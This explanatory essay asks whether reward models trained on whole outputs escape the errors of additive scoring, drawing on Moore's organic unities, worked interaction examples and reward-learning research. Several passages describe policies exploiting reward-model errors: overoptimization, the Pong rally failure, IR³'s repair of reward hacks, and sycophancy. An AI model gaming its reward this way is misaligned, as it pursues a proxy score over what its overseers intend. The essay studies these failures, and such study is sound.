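# Do reward models trained on whole outcomes avoid the errors of scoring parts separately?

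## Organic unities, additive scores and reward models

In moral philosophy, an organic unity is a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values its parts have on their own. The British philosopher G. E. Moore gave the term this sense in 1903. A reward model is a neural network that learns from human or AI judgments to give its input a numerical score for quality. Developers then train another system, such as a chatbot or a robot controller, to produce outputs that get high scores. Researchers call this second system the policy.

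If a combination can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, an AI system that rates parts separately and maximizes the total will sometimes pursue the wrong thing. The common reply to this objection is that modern reward models learn from judgments of whole outputs, so they don't need to add up scores for the parts. This reply is partly correct. How much of the rest holds depends on what the reward models learn and what happens when a policy is optimized for high scores.

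### Moore's principle

In "The Subject-Matter of Ethics", the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore wrote that a whole's value "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts". Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, introduces the subject with a life and its days. Each day can go well or badly for the person living it, and a life consists only of days. By Moore's reasoning, we still can't assume that the life's value is the total of its days' values, though that is the simplest view.

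He was confident that two good things can form a whole immensely better than their sum, and that two bad things can form one much worse than theirs. He was less sure that adding something bad could ever improve a whole, but thought ethics had to allow for it. Later in the book he discussed punishment, arguing that wickedness and pain are both bad, but that wickedness together with its punishment may be less bad than their sum.

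Moore's main illustration is the consciousness of a beautiful object. He thought a beautiful object that nobody perceives has comparatively little value, and he noted that most people would say it has none. When someone is aware of the object, the whole seems to have great value. Moore argued that this value cannot simply be the value of consciousness added to that of the object, because some states of being conscious of dull things have hardly any value, even when the object is neutral and so cannot be lowering the total. The great value appears only when awareness and beauty occur together.

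Moore also held that a part has the same value inside the whole as outside it, and that the surplus belongs to the whole. So someone could rate every part correctly and still get the value of the whole wrong by adding up the ratings.

Moore was writing about intrinsic value, the value things have in themselves. Most of the combinations that matter in scoring an AI system's output are more practical. For example, a drug dose that is right for one patient is good in an answer about that patient and bad in an answer about another. In both cases the value of the whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and the objection to additive scoring depends only on that.

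### The interaction in numbers

An imaginary museum has two rooms, one painting and one visitor. The values in the table are invented but follow Moore's example. An empty room is worth 0, a painting that nobody sees is worth 1, a visitor looking at a blank wall is worth 1, and a visitor looking at the painting is worth 10.

| What is in the room | Value | Sum of separate ratings | Closest additive score |
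|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Painting only | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Visitor only | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Both | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The interaction is the part of a whole's score that no sum of separate component scores can reproduce. For two parts, the formula is:

V(both) − V(first) − V(second) + V(neither)

Here that gives 10 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 8.

An additive score is the sum, weighted or unweighted, of separate ratings for each component. Suppose an additive scorer runs the museum and decides where the visitor goes. If the visitor stands in front of the painting, one room scores 2 and the other 0. If the visitor stands in the other room, each room scores 1. The total is 2 either way, so the scorer is indifferent between joining the parts and producing them apart, although the true totals are 10 joined and 2 apart. If opening the door between the rooms reduces the value by even 0.01, the scorer keeps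 it shut, giving up 8 units of value to avoid losing 0.01.

Changing the weights does not help, because an additive score gives the same total whether the painting and the visitor are together or apart. Suppose an empty room scores c, the painting adds a and the visitor adds b. The two rooms total (c + a + b) + c with the painting and visitor together and (c + a) + (c + b) with them apart, and both equal 2c + a + b. The last column of the table shows the least-squares additive fit to the four true values. It is off by 2 in every row and still gives both arrangements the same total.

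Statisticians have long studied this under the same name. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) defines a function as having an interaction between two inputs if it can't be written as a function of the first plus a function of the second. The museum values follow the formula x + y + 8xy, where x is 1 if the painting is present and 0 if it is absent, y is the same for the visitor, and the product term 8xy is the interaction. The paper's everyday example is judging the sentiment of a film review, where the word "good" normally makes the review more positive but after "not" makes it more negative.

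"Not good" is an example of a sign-reversing interaction, which is strong enough that a component that adds value in one setting subtracts it in another. Such interactions are especially dangerous for an additive scorer. In the museum example, the separate ratings at least rank the room with both parts first. But suppose two medicines are each worth 1 to a patient when taken alone and −5 when taken together, and taking neither is worth 0. The interaction is −5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −7. The separate ratings add up to 2 for the patient who takes both, so the worst of the four outcomes ranks first, and a system that maximizes the sum will choose it.

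### The objection and the reply

Many AI systems evaluate options by adding up separate scores. The planning software in a self-driving car typically picks the trajectory with the best total score, a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. The objection to such systems is that a weighted sum can't capture value that depends on how the components combine, so wherever that kind of value matters, the system is optimizing something other than overall value.

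Ruth Chang, a philosopher who holds the chair of jurisprudence at Oxford, raised a version of this worry in a February 2025 talk, which Cheng reports in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. She described two mistakes about value in AI design. One is to pursue a stand-in that involves no evaluation, as when a hiring algorithm looks for applicants whose CVs resemble those of current staff. The other is to handle trade-offs by listing several criteria, weighting them, and adjusting the weights until the outputs seem acceptable. The museum example shows one way this can fail. If the criteria interact, no set of weights is right, and adjusting them only moves the errors from some cases to others.

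Chang's own argument is slightly different. Her main complaint about trade-offs is that some options are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Careers in law and philosophy might be an example. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang writes that current technological design "makes no room for hard choices" of this kind. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she argued that systems which force a ranking on such options distort the values at stake. She proposes building systems that recognize hard choices and hand them to people. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her project to develop such tools and quotes her on the danger of systems that "misrepresent human values by trying to approximate them using surface-level data points".

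Parity and organic unity are different problems. Organic unity concerns how the value of a whole relates to the values of its parts, and a single number can capture it, as when the visitor in front of the painting gets a 10. Parity concerns how two wholes compare, and scoring each with a single number rules it out, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A reward model that handled every interaction between parts correctly would still have to rank one career above the other or score them equally. Scoring whole outputs can therefore answer the objection to adding up parts, but not the part of Chang's criticism that concerns parity.

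The reply starts from a factual doubt raised in an online discussion of Chang's work. A commenter suspected that no major language model has a reward model that really evaluates helpfulness and harmlessness separately and then combines them in a way that ignores context. Training on a mixture of specialized datasets, with some broader supervision, would in the commenter's view let a model generalize from the examples instead of applying one fixed trade-off between the two qualities. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, made a similar point against one of Chang's columns. He wrote that deep learning systems weigh many complex possibilities and pick up values from the examples people give them. He did not find this reassuring, since the examples contain people's actual values, including their conflicts.

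The post under discussion proposed judging whole outputs as the solution. Instead of training one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, developers would ask people which response is better for humanity and train on the answers. This would produce a whole-outcome evaluator, a learned model or AI judge that gives one score to a complete output. Many reward models already fit that description, as do many LLM judges, which are language models that developers prompt to evaluate outputs. But some developers still use additive scoring, in which they score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria that often carry weights.

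Critics also question the evidence that whole-outcome evaluators learn from. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. For a reward model, a preference is usually just a person's choice between two outputs.

### How comparisons become a reward

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard procedure for language models. A judge sees a prompt and two complete responses and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a score, r1 and r2, and a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns the scores into the probability that a judge prefers response 1:

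P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

The probability is 0.73 with scores of 2 and 1, and 0.5 with equal scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because only the difference matters. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, but this doesn't affect the interaction. The formula adds two of the four scores and subtracts the other two, so a constant added to all four cancels.

Judges choose between whole responses without being asked to rate their components, and training adjusts the network to make those choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the judge's choice. If one response has score 2 and the other has score 1, the loss is about 0.31 when the judge chose the higher-scoring response and about 1.31, with a larger correction, when the judge chose the lower-scoring one.

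Developers usually build the network by taking an existing language model and attaching a small final layer that outputs one number. That layer computes a weighted sum of the network's internal features. Unlike scores given to separate parts, each of these features can depend on the entire prompt and response, so interactions between parts can arise before the sum.

Next comes the policy. It receives a prompt and produces a response, the reward model gives the complete response a single number, and an optimization algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that responses with higher numbers become more likely. Then the cycle repeats with another prompt. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT largely followed, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 in this loop. No judge looks at the new responses as they come out. The reward model takes the judge's place,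 and from here on its errors become targets. (Chatbot training now has other stages too, including some where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics.)

Developers usually add a restraint. KL distance is a measure of how far training has moved a policy's outputs from those of its starting version, and most implementations subtract a penalty for it:

adjusted reward = reward-model score − β × KL distance

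The number β sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the distance, the software samples responses from the current policy and compares each one's probability now with its probability under the starting version. Suppose the starting version would have given some response one time in a thousand and the current policy gives it one time in ten. The natural logarithm of that hundredfold increase is about 4.6, so with β = 1 the penalty subtracts about 4.6 points from the response's reward.

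The penalty doesn't depend on how good a response is, so it lowers the scores of equally strange good and bad responses by the same amount. It keeps the policy near the kind of text the starting version produces, which is often close to what the judges compared, where the reward model has the most data. A large enough score can still outweigh the penalty. If the reward model wrongly credits some combination with an interaction of 8, that more than offsets a penalty of 4.6.

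### Three questions about an evaluator

The claim that an evaluator "judges the whole output" could be about what it can express, what it has learned, or how reliably it works in use, and each of these needs a separate test.

An additive score cannot represent interactions, as the algebra showed. Neural networks can, and Tsang and colleagues consider the ability to find interactions automatically a main reason for the networks' success. Interactions across time are also hard to represent in classical reinforcement learning, where the total reward is a sum of rewards for single time steps. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that such a sum cannot easily express the desire to keep a promise, or the value of a coherent story, unless the designer includes the relevant history in the description of each step. A function that scores the whole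 sequence at once can express both.

An evaluator that can represent any interaction still has to learn the right ones from training, and its flexibility makes this harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Perhaps the person likes apples more, but a function that assigns a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases explains the behavior just as well, and choosing between the two explanations requires further assumptions. The museum example has the same difficulty. If the training comparisons include empty rooms, unseen paintings and visitors facing blank walls, but never a visitor in front of a painting, they fit a value of 10 for that outcome no better than 2 or −5. The network will still output some number for it. Agricultural researchers had met this problem by the 1920s, when the statistician Ronald Fisher stressed that only experiments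 covering the combinations of factors could give information about interactions.

Having the combination in the data helps, but perhaps less than one would expect, because pairwise choices measure large gaps poorly. Suppose judges choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, with one unit of value equal to one unit of score. Between a room worth 10 and a room worth 1, they would pick the worse room about once in 8,100 comparisons. If the better room were worth only 7, they would pick the worse one about once in 400. A few dozen comparisons will therefore show that the combination is worth more than 2, but give very little evidence about whether it is worth 7 or 10. The size of the interaction matters whenever joining the parts means giving up something else of value.

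A reward model can be accurate on every kind of output that judges have compared and still be wrong about a combination of components that each occur in the training data but never, or almost never, together. Such errors might hardly matter for outputs picked at random, but each training update moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including outputs that the reward model overrates. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(score/β) and then rescales. With β = 1, a response that the reward model overrates by 8 points ends up roughly 3,000 times more likely, relative to the alternatives, than it should be. Researchers use the term "overoptimization" for training past the point where a rising reward-model score still means better outputs.

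## A reward model trained on short clips of behavior

The experiment that popularized training reward models on human comparisons had people judge wholes, but its reward model still worked by adding.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without giving them a score. A person watched two clips of an agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. The person could also mark a tie or answer "can't tell". The researchers trained the reward model on these choices while the policy was training, and took new clips from the policy's latest behavior.

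This took little human effort. Contractors answered most queries in three to five seconds, and the experiments with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. Most policies improved a lot, but the one playing Q*bert never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

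In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, although nobody had a formula for rewarding backflips. It learned this after the researchers had made 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

The team also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the policy then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the policy had moved on to kinds of play that the early clips didn't cover. This is an early example of a learned reward failing on behavior missing from its training data, and it is unrelated to additivity. The team concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes.

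### One verdict, many steps

The formula for predicting a person's choice was the Bradley–Terry model, with each clip's score defined as a sum:

score of clip = r(step 1) + r(step 2) + … + r(last step)

Here r is the network's output for a single step, based on what the policy observed and did in that step. A robot clip had 15 to 60 steps. The person gave one verdict on the whole clip, and the network was trained to output per-step rewards whose totals would predict that verdict.

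The network could still represent interactions within a step and capture some judgments that look holistic. In one task a robot arm had to stay close to a target, and raters were told that being near for a while and far for a while was worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. A sum can express this if the penalty at each step is the square of the distance. Distances of 0 and 2 then give a total penalty of 4, while distances of 1 and 1 give 2. But no such sum can make the value of one step depend on what happened at another, so having raters judge whole clips doesn't by itself produce a non-additive evaluator.

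Christiano and colleagues noted that a network with memory could instead base the reward on the whole sequence of observations. Their Atari model did this to a small extent, using the last four frames, about a quarter of a second of play. The raters were also told to judge only what they saw in the clip and not to worry about how the player had got into its situation.

### The key and the treasure

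Suppose a treasure chest is worth 10 to an agent that has already collected the key and nothing to one that hasn't. Each clip lasts two steps, and at each step the reward model receives a state containing only the agent's position. Let k, t and e be the rewards the model gives for being at the key, at the treasure and elsewhere.

| Clip | True value | Sum when the state is position only | Sum when the state also records the key |
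|---|---|---|---|
| Key, then treasure | 10 | k + t | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Treasure, then key | 0 | t + k | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Key, then elsewhere | 0 | k + e | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Elsewhere, then treasure | 0 | e + t | 0 + 0 = 0 |

If the reward model's only input is position, the first two clips get the same score whatever the values of k, t and e. Even if a thousand raters all preferred the first clip, the model would still predict a 50% chance of that choice, and more data or a bigger network wouldn't change this.

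In the last column, the state also includes whether the agent holds the key. Being at the treasure with and without the key are now different states, so the model can give them rewards of 10 and 0, and every sum is right. Researchers call this state augmentation. The policy needs this information too, since position alone doesn't determine whether the agent should head for the key or the treasure.

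This is the basis for a common defense of summed rewards, which is that adding over time is harmless if each state summarizes the relevant history. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the general version. Let u be the value of a history, and define the reward for a step as the change it makes:

reward for step = u(history including the step) − u(history before it)

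When the rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the value of the whole history (counting the empty history as 0). In the example, u is 0 at the start, 0 after the key and 10 after the treasure, so the rewards are 0 and 10. This works for any way of valuing whole histories, however strongly their parts interact, because the step rewards already include those interactions.

However, these rewards generally require a complete memory of the history. Bowling and colleagues also prove the conditions under which a reward based only on the latest observation and action is enough. The standard axioms of rational choice must hold, and placing the same step before two histories must multiply the difference in value between them by a fixed factor, which can depend on the step but not on the histories. The key example breaks the second condition. Without the key, going to the treasure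 and wandering elsewhere are equally worthless, so the difference is 0. Placing "collect the key" before both makes the difference 10, but multiplying 0 by any factor gives 0.

The defense fails whenever the state leaves out something that matters. *Remember What Changes the Odds* (2026) describes a robot at rest beside a button. The camera view can be the same before a press, after a failed press and after a successful one, but the robot should act differently in each case. The paper proposes a memory that stores events that substantially change the estimated chance of success.

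A full record of events may not be enough either. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines goals that involve risk, several objectives at once, or what an agent can do. For example, an instruction to always keep a way back open concerns options the agent may never use, so a record of what it did may not show them.

### Reward models with memory

A designer who knows about the key can add it to the state by hand. Early, Bewley and colleagues tested whether a model could learn what information to keep from earlier steps (*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, 2022). They used an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries a hidden state from each step to the next, and one of their tasks was nearly identical to the example above. An agent moved around a flat area for up to 100 steps, and the treasure zone gave a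 reward only if the agent had visited the key zone first. The state contained only the agent's x and y coordinates. The models learned from the total reward of each complete run.

A model that added up independent step rewards had a mean squared error of 7.764 in predicting those totals. The LSTM design that did best across the five tasks had an error of 0.391. It also added up step rewards, but each could depend on the LSTM's hidden state. Inspection showed that this state had come to separate runs with the key from runs without it. The agent also received the hidden state during policy training. This mattered because agents trained on the true reward but without the hidden information did poorly.

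Another of the LSTM designs was closer to a whole-outcome evaluator. It processed the entire run and produced one score, and Early and colleagues then calculated step rewards as the differences between successive scores, much like the formula from Bowling and colleagues. In the key task it predicted totals slightly better than the others, with an error of 0.360, but its step rewards were about as inaccurate as those of the model with no memory (errors of 0.010 and 0.011, against 0.001 for the best design). The difference formula gives exact step rewards when u is exact, but a learned u can be accurate at the end of a run and inaccurate in the middle.

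All the labels in these experiments came from a program. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used human choices, though the humans were the researchers themselves. Their model scores a clip as a weighted sum in which each step's reward depends on everything in the clip up to that point, and each step's weight depends on the entire clip:

score of clip = w1 × r1 + w2 × r2 + … + wH × rH

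If the weights are all 1 and each reward depends only on the current step, this is the same as the 2017 model. The extra flexibility helped most in mazes that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, policies trained with Preference Transformer averaged 49.35, compared with 20.16 for independent step rewards and 58.79 for the task's own reward. With 300 comparisons, the one-legged robot also learned a double backflip, which it failed to learn from independent step rewards. The backflip is probably the paper's clearest evidence that history mattered, because counting rotations requires memory.

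The maze scores are harder to interpret. An LSTM reward model based on the design of Early and colleagues also had memory but averaged only 24.29. Preference Transformer also did well when a program generated the choices by adding up independent step rewards, so some of its advantage must come from giving the policy more useful guidance rather than from capturing interactions in human judgment. Policy training used only the rewards r, without the weights, so the policy was not maximizing the score that had been fitted to people's choices.

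### What people judge when they watch a clip

People may also consider what would happen after a clip ends, which summed reward leaves out. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare a car speeding towards a wall with a car that escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. If the first clip ends before the impact, it has the higher summed reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

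The alternative they propose is regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. When chance plays no role, the formula is:

regret = V(start) − (summed reward in the clip + V(end))

V is the best total reward still obtainable from a state. Suppose a crash has a reward of −50 and a scrape has a reward of −1. The first car starts safe, but by the end of the clip a crash is unavoidable, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 50) = 50. The second car could not have avoided the scrape, so its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0.

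To test this on people, Knox and colleagues taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards expressed as dollars, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. Regret predicted the choices better than summed reward, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, while guessing would give 0.69. These losses correspond to assigning the participant's actual choice a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50% respectively (as geometric means), so the improvement is modest. Policies based on regret were near-optimal more often when there were few preferences to learn from. With larger sets, both methods always produced near-optimal policies.

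This result is evidence against adding up rewards, but not against adding over time, because a clip's regret is the sum of its steps' regrets. The game also could not have revealed a key-and-treasure effect, because the van's position was the complete state and the coins stayed where they were after the van reached them.

The same group later asked why summed reward works as well as it does. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that if people judge by regret, a model that assumes summed reward learns how much worse each action is than the best one. Using those numbers as rewards leaves the best policies unchanged, provided the best action in every state gets exactly 0. Estimation errors can break that condition. For example, if a loop of actions gets a positive total, the policy may repeat it forever.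 They conclude that mistaking these numbers for rewards does little harm if developers deal with such errors.

Using regret also assumes that raters know how the environment works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, instead add the rater's own, possibly wrong, estimate of what will follow the clip to the summed reward. A model can then separate what someone wants from what they mistakenly expect to happen.

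### Reward models for behavior in 2025 and 2026

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) write in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* that most work on learning rewards from preferences between behaviors still follows the 2017 formula. They replace the usual loss function but still add up the rewards, including in experiments on driving styles in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), people explain their choices, and the method also learns a reward for each state and action and compares the totals.

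Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the summed reward but ask people to compare full runs instead of short clips, to limit the errors that come from a wrong model of human choice. This makes sense given the regret formula, because regret and summed reward rank two runs the same way if both start in the same state and continue to the end of the task, and chance plays no role. Comparing full runs doesn't help with the key, though, if the state still leaves it out.

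Other methods track history explicitly. *RLAF* (2025) derives preferences from an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events occur and can therefore record their order. In robotics, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that estimate how far a robot has got with a task. It describes progress as dependent on history, yet many of the models it covers use only a single observation. Others use a sequence of frames, but those that need the full run can score it only after it ends.

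Other evaluators give one score to a whole video of a robot, but a single score provides little information about which actions earned it. RoboReward, for example, rates a video from 1 to 5. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) found that, in a simulated task of opening a microwave, RoboReward beat a plain success-or-failure signal but did worse than every method that gave a reward at each step. Partly for this reason, developers have an incentive to keep step-by-step rewards even when they also judge whole runs. *Robometer* (2026) combines the two.

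## What chatbot reward models compute

A chatbot reward model gives one score to a complete response, so it doesn't add up rewards over time as the 2017 model did. Its last step is still a sum, but it adds up internal features of the network rather than parts of the response.

### From text to a score

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, describe the usual design. The prompt and response enter the network as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network keeps a list of numbers for every token, and each layer updates the list using the lists of earlier tokens. By the end, the list for the last token can reflect anything in the prompt and the response. This list is called the hidden state. A linear layer, which replaces the one that predicted the next word in the original language model, multiplies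 each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight and adds the results:

score = w1 × h1 + w2 × h2 + … + wd × hd

In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta, d is 4,096.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also attach a second linear layer, which separately rates qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. One version of their system averages these ratings to get the reward, so each quality adds to the total separately. But the coherence rating is computed from the same hidden state as the other scores, so it can depend on how the whole response fits together.

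### Additive in what?

The formula is additive over the numbers h1 to hd. How the earlier layers compute those numbers determines whether the score is also additive over the parts of the response.

In a milder version of the two-medicine example from the first section, a response scores 1 for recommending either medicine A or medicine B alone, but −1 for recommending both, because they are dangerous together. A network with two internal features can score these cases correctly. The first feature, h1, is the number of medicines recommended. The second, h2, is h1 − 1 or 0, whichever is larger, so it is positive only when the response recommends both medicines. Cutting off a value at 0 in this way is a standard operation in neural networks.

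| Response recommends | h1 | h2 | Score = h1 − 3 × h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | −1 |

In every row the score is a weighted sum of h1 and h2, but the interaction between the two recommendations is −1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −3. This interaction is sign-reversing because adding B raises the score by 1 point if the response doesn't mention A and lowers it by 2 if it does.

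Calling a reward model additive means little without saying what it adds up. Every reward model is additive over some set of features, because the score itself could be the only feature. The objection to adding up parts is about things like recommendations, facts and sentences, and a linear last layer doesn't show whether the model scores those separately and adds the results.

### Reward models built on sparse autoencoders

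The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites the hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a very large set, and it is intended to make each feature match a recognizable idea. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into a reward model called SARM. The 8-billion-parameter version has 65,536 features, and at most 192 are active for any response. The score is the sum of the active features' strengths, each multiplied by a learned weight. Among the features that raise the score, one responds to calculations and programming and another to ethical considerations. SARM did better than conventional reward models in the paper's tests, so making the sum explicit doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

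This is still not a sum over parts of the response, since each feature can depend on the whole text. Only the 192 strongest features count, so a new paragraph can activate one feature and push another out of that set.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, do something similar without access to the original reward model. They collect responses from a chatbot before and after its reward training, and train a new reward network to tell the two sets apart. They point out that because the last layer is linear, splitting the hidden state into a sum of parts also splits the score into a sum. The reconstructed scores had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true scores.

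They then look for features that contribute unusually much to the scores of known reward hacks (responses that score well without being good), and remove or penalize those features. Because each feature has one fixed weight, this works well for features that are misleading wherever they occur. When a phrase is good in one context and bad in another, the repair works only if the network already represents the two cases with different features.

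### What universal approximation guarantees

The two-feature network in the medicine example works because its weights were picked by hand to fit. Universal approximation theorems show that suitable weights exist for a very wide range of functions. In the classic version, for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs and any margin of error, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin of the function across the whole range.

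When the components are yes-or-no, a network can represent any pattern of interactions among them because it can have a separate unit for each combination. Each unit switches on only for its combination, and its weight can be set to that combination's value.

However, thirty components have more than a billion combinations, and the theorems don't guarantee that a network of practical size is enough. They also don't guarantee that training will find the right weights, that the training data contains enough information to identify them, or that the network will be accurate outside the chosen range. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on what networks can express and notes that it describes the best case under idealized assumptions, not the structures that training produces. The theorems refute the claim that a neural reward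 model has to be additive over parts, but a trained one might still be close to additive.

### Explaining a reward model with a few objectives

Some evidence seems to suggest that it is. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, tried to replace reward models with short lists of plain-language objectives. Their system, Obj-Disco, uses saved versions of a policy from several stages of its training against the reward model. It starts with an empty list and repeats four steps:

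1. Draw 100 random prompts and keep the 25 on which the current list predicts the reward worst.
2. Show a language model how the policy's responses to these prompts changed during training, three prompts at a time, and ask it for two objectives that could explain the changes.
3. Have an LLM judge rate the responses on each proposed objective, refit the formula that predicts the reward, and pick the objective that lowers the error most.
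4. Keep that objective only if other LLM judges, given its description, assign similar ratings, and if its average rating follows a predictable trend over the course of training.

The search is greedy because each round looks for the best single addition to the list and doesn't reconsider earlier choices. To limit overfitting, Chen and colleagues fit the formula on the earlier versions of the policy and measure its error on the last one.

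The researchers used two language models as policies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and two common training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, multi-turn dialogue, following instructions, and a mixture that included mathematics, coding and safety. In the controlled experiments, the true reward was a sum of three objectives the researchers had chosen. In the other experiments, it came from a reward model. For the instruction task, they trained this model to prefer friendly and funny answers. For the other tasks, they used a popular open-source one.

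The main finding is that the discovered objectives capture more than 90% of "reward behavior". To calculate this, Chen and colleagues trained a new policy on the formula, scored its responses with the true reward, and divided its mean score by that of a policy trained directly on the true reward. If the first policy averages 7.5 and the second averages 8, the result is 94%. This percentage is not the share of variation in scores that the formula explains.

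The ratio doesn't account for the policy's score before training. If the untrained policy averaged 7 in this example, the formula produced only half of the improvement. Adding 100 to every score would raise the ratio to 99.5%, even though adding a constant doesn't change the preferences a Bradley–Terry reward model predicts. In a more direct comparison, 16 people saw a response from the original trained policy and chose the most similar of four others. They picked the Obj-Disco policy's response 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the best rival method and 20.6% for the untrained model. Guessing would give 25%, so the Obj-Disco policy's advantage is real but modest.

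### Which formulas could contain interactions

The method allows different formulas for combining the objectives. Linear regression gives a weighted sum, which has no interactions between objectives. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, and it can contain interactions because the effect of one objective within a tree can depend on the value of another.

All the main results used linear regression with non-negative weights. In one side experiment, Chen and colleagues tried gradient boosting and a small neural network, which did about as well as the weighted sum. But the true reward in that controlled dialogue experiment was an equally weighted sum of ratings for thoroughness, ethics and clarity, so there were no interactions between the objectives for the more flexible methods to capture. We can't tell from this experiment whether those methods would have done better than the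 weighted sum on the open-source reward models.

Even if a weighted sum of objectives perfectly predicted a reward model's scores, that would not show that the model adds up the parts of a response. For one reward model from the Skywork family, the objective with the largest weight (1.20) was to "enhance coherence and logical structure in explanations". Adding up separate ratings of each sentence would not measure a response's coherence. The LLM judge rates the whole response, so the ratings that the formula adds can already reflect interactions between sentences.

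The lists can also differ between runs. In one run on a small reward model for helpfulness, Obj-Disco found the objective "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". Another run on the same reward model produced "reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities". Both had small weights (0.08 and 0.03). It is therefore safer to treat the objectives as descriptions that predict the reward model's scores than as the components it actually uses to compute them.

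Obj-Disco builds on earlier findings that simple, readable features can predict people's preferences. Chen and colleagues cite three such studies, including one by Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. These successful predictions may suggest, but do not prove, that the preferences, or the reward models trained on them, are roughly additive.

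### A good fit that ranks the worst outcome first

The medicine example shows how that conclusion can be wrong. Suppose 20% of responses recommend only A, 20% recommend only B, and 0.1% recommend both. Someone approximates the true values by giving each response 1 point for each medicine it recommends.

| Response recommends | Share of responses | True value | Additive rule A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
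| Neither | 59.9% | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.1% | −1 | 2 |

A common measure of fit is R-squared, the share of the variation in the true values that a rule accounts for. The rule is wrong only in the last row, where it is off by 3. Its mean squared error is therefore 0.001 × 9 = 0.009. The variance of the true values is about 0.242, so

R-squared = 1 − 0.009 / 0.242 ≈ 0.96

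The rule accounts for 96% of the variation but gives its highest score to the only harmful response. Fitting the weights by least squares doesn't help, because the best additive rule still gives about 1.97 to a response that recommends both medicines.

Ordinary tests would probably miss the problem. If judges compare random pairs of responses, only about one pair in 500 includes the dangerous combination, and a random sample of 200 responses has an 82% chance of not including it. But a policy trained to maximize the rule's score would learn to recommend both medicines.

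A high R-squared does rule out strong interactions in common combinations. If 2% of responses recommended both medicines, and the shares recommending only A and only B stayed the same, the best additive rule would have an R-squared of about 0.47. So a good fit is evidence that scores are roughly additive for the kinds of responses in the sample, weighted by how often they occur.

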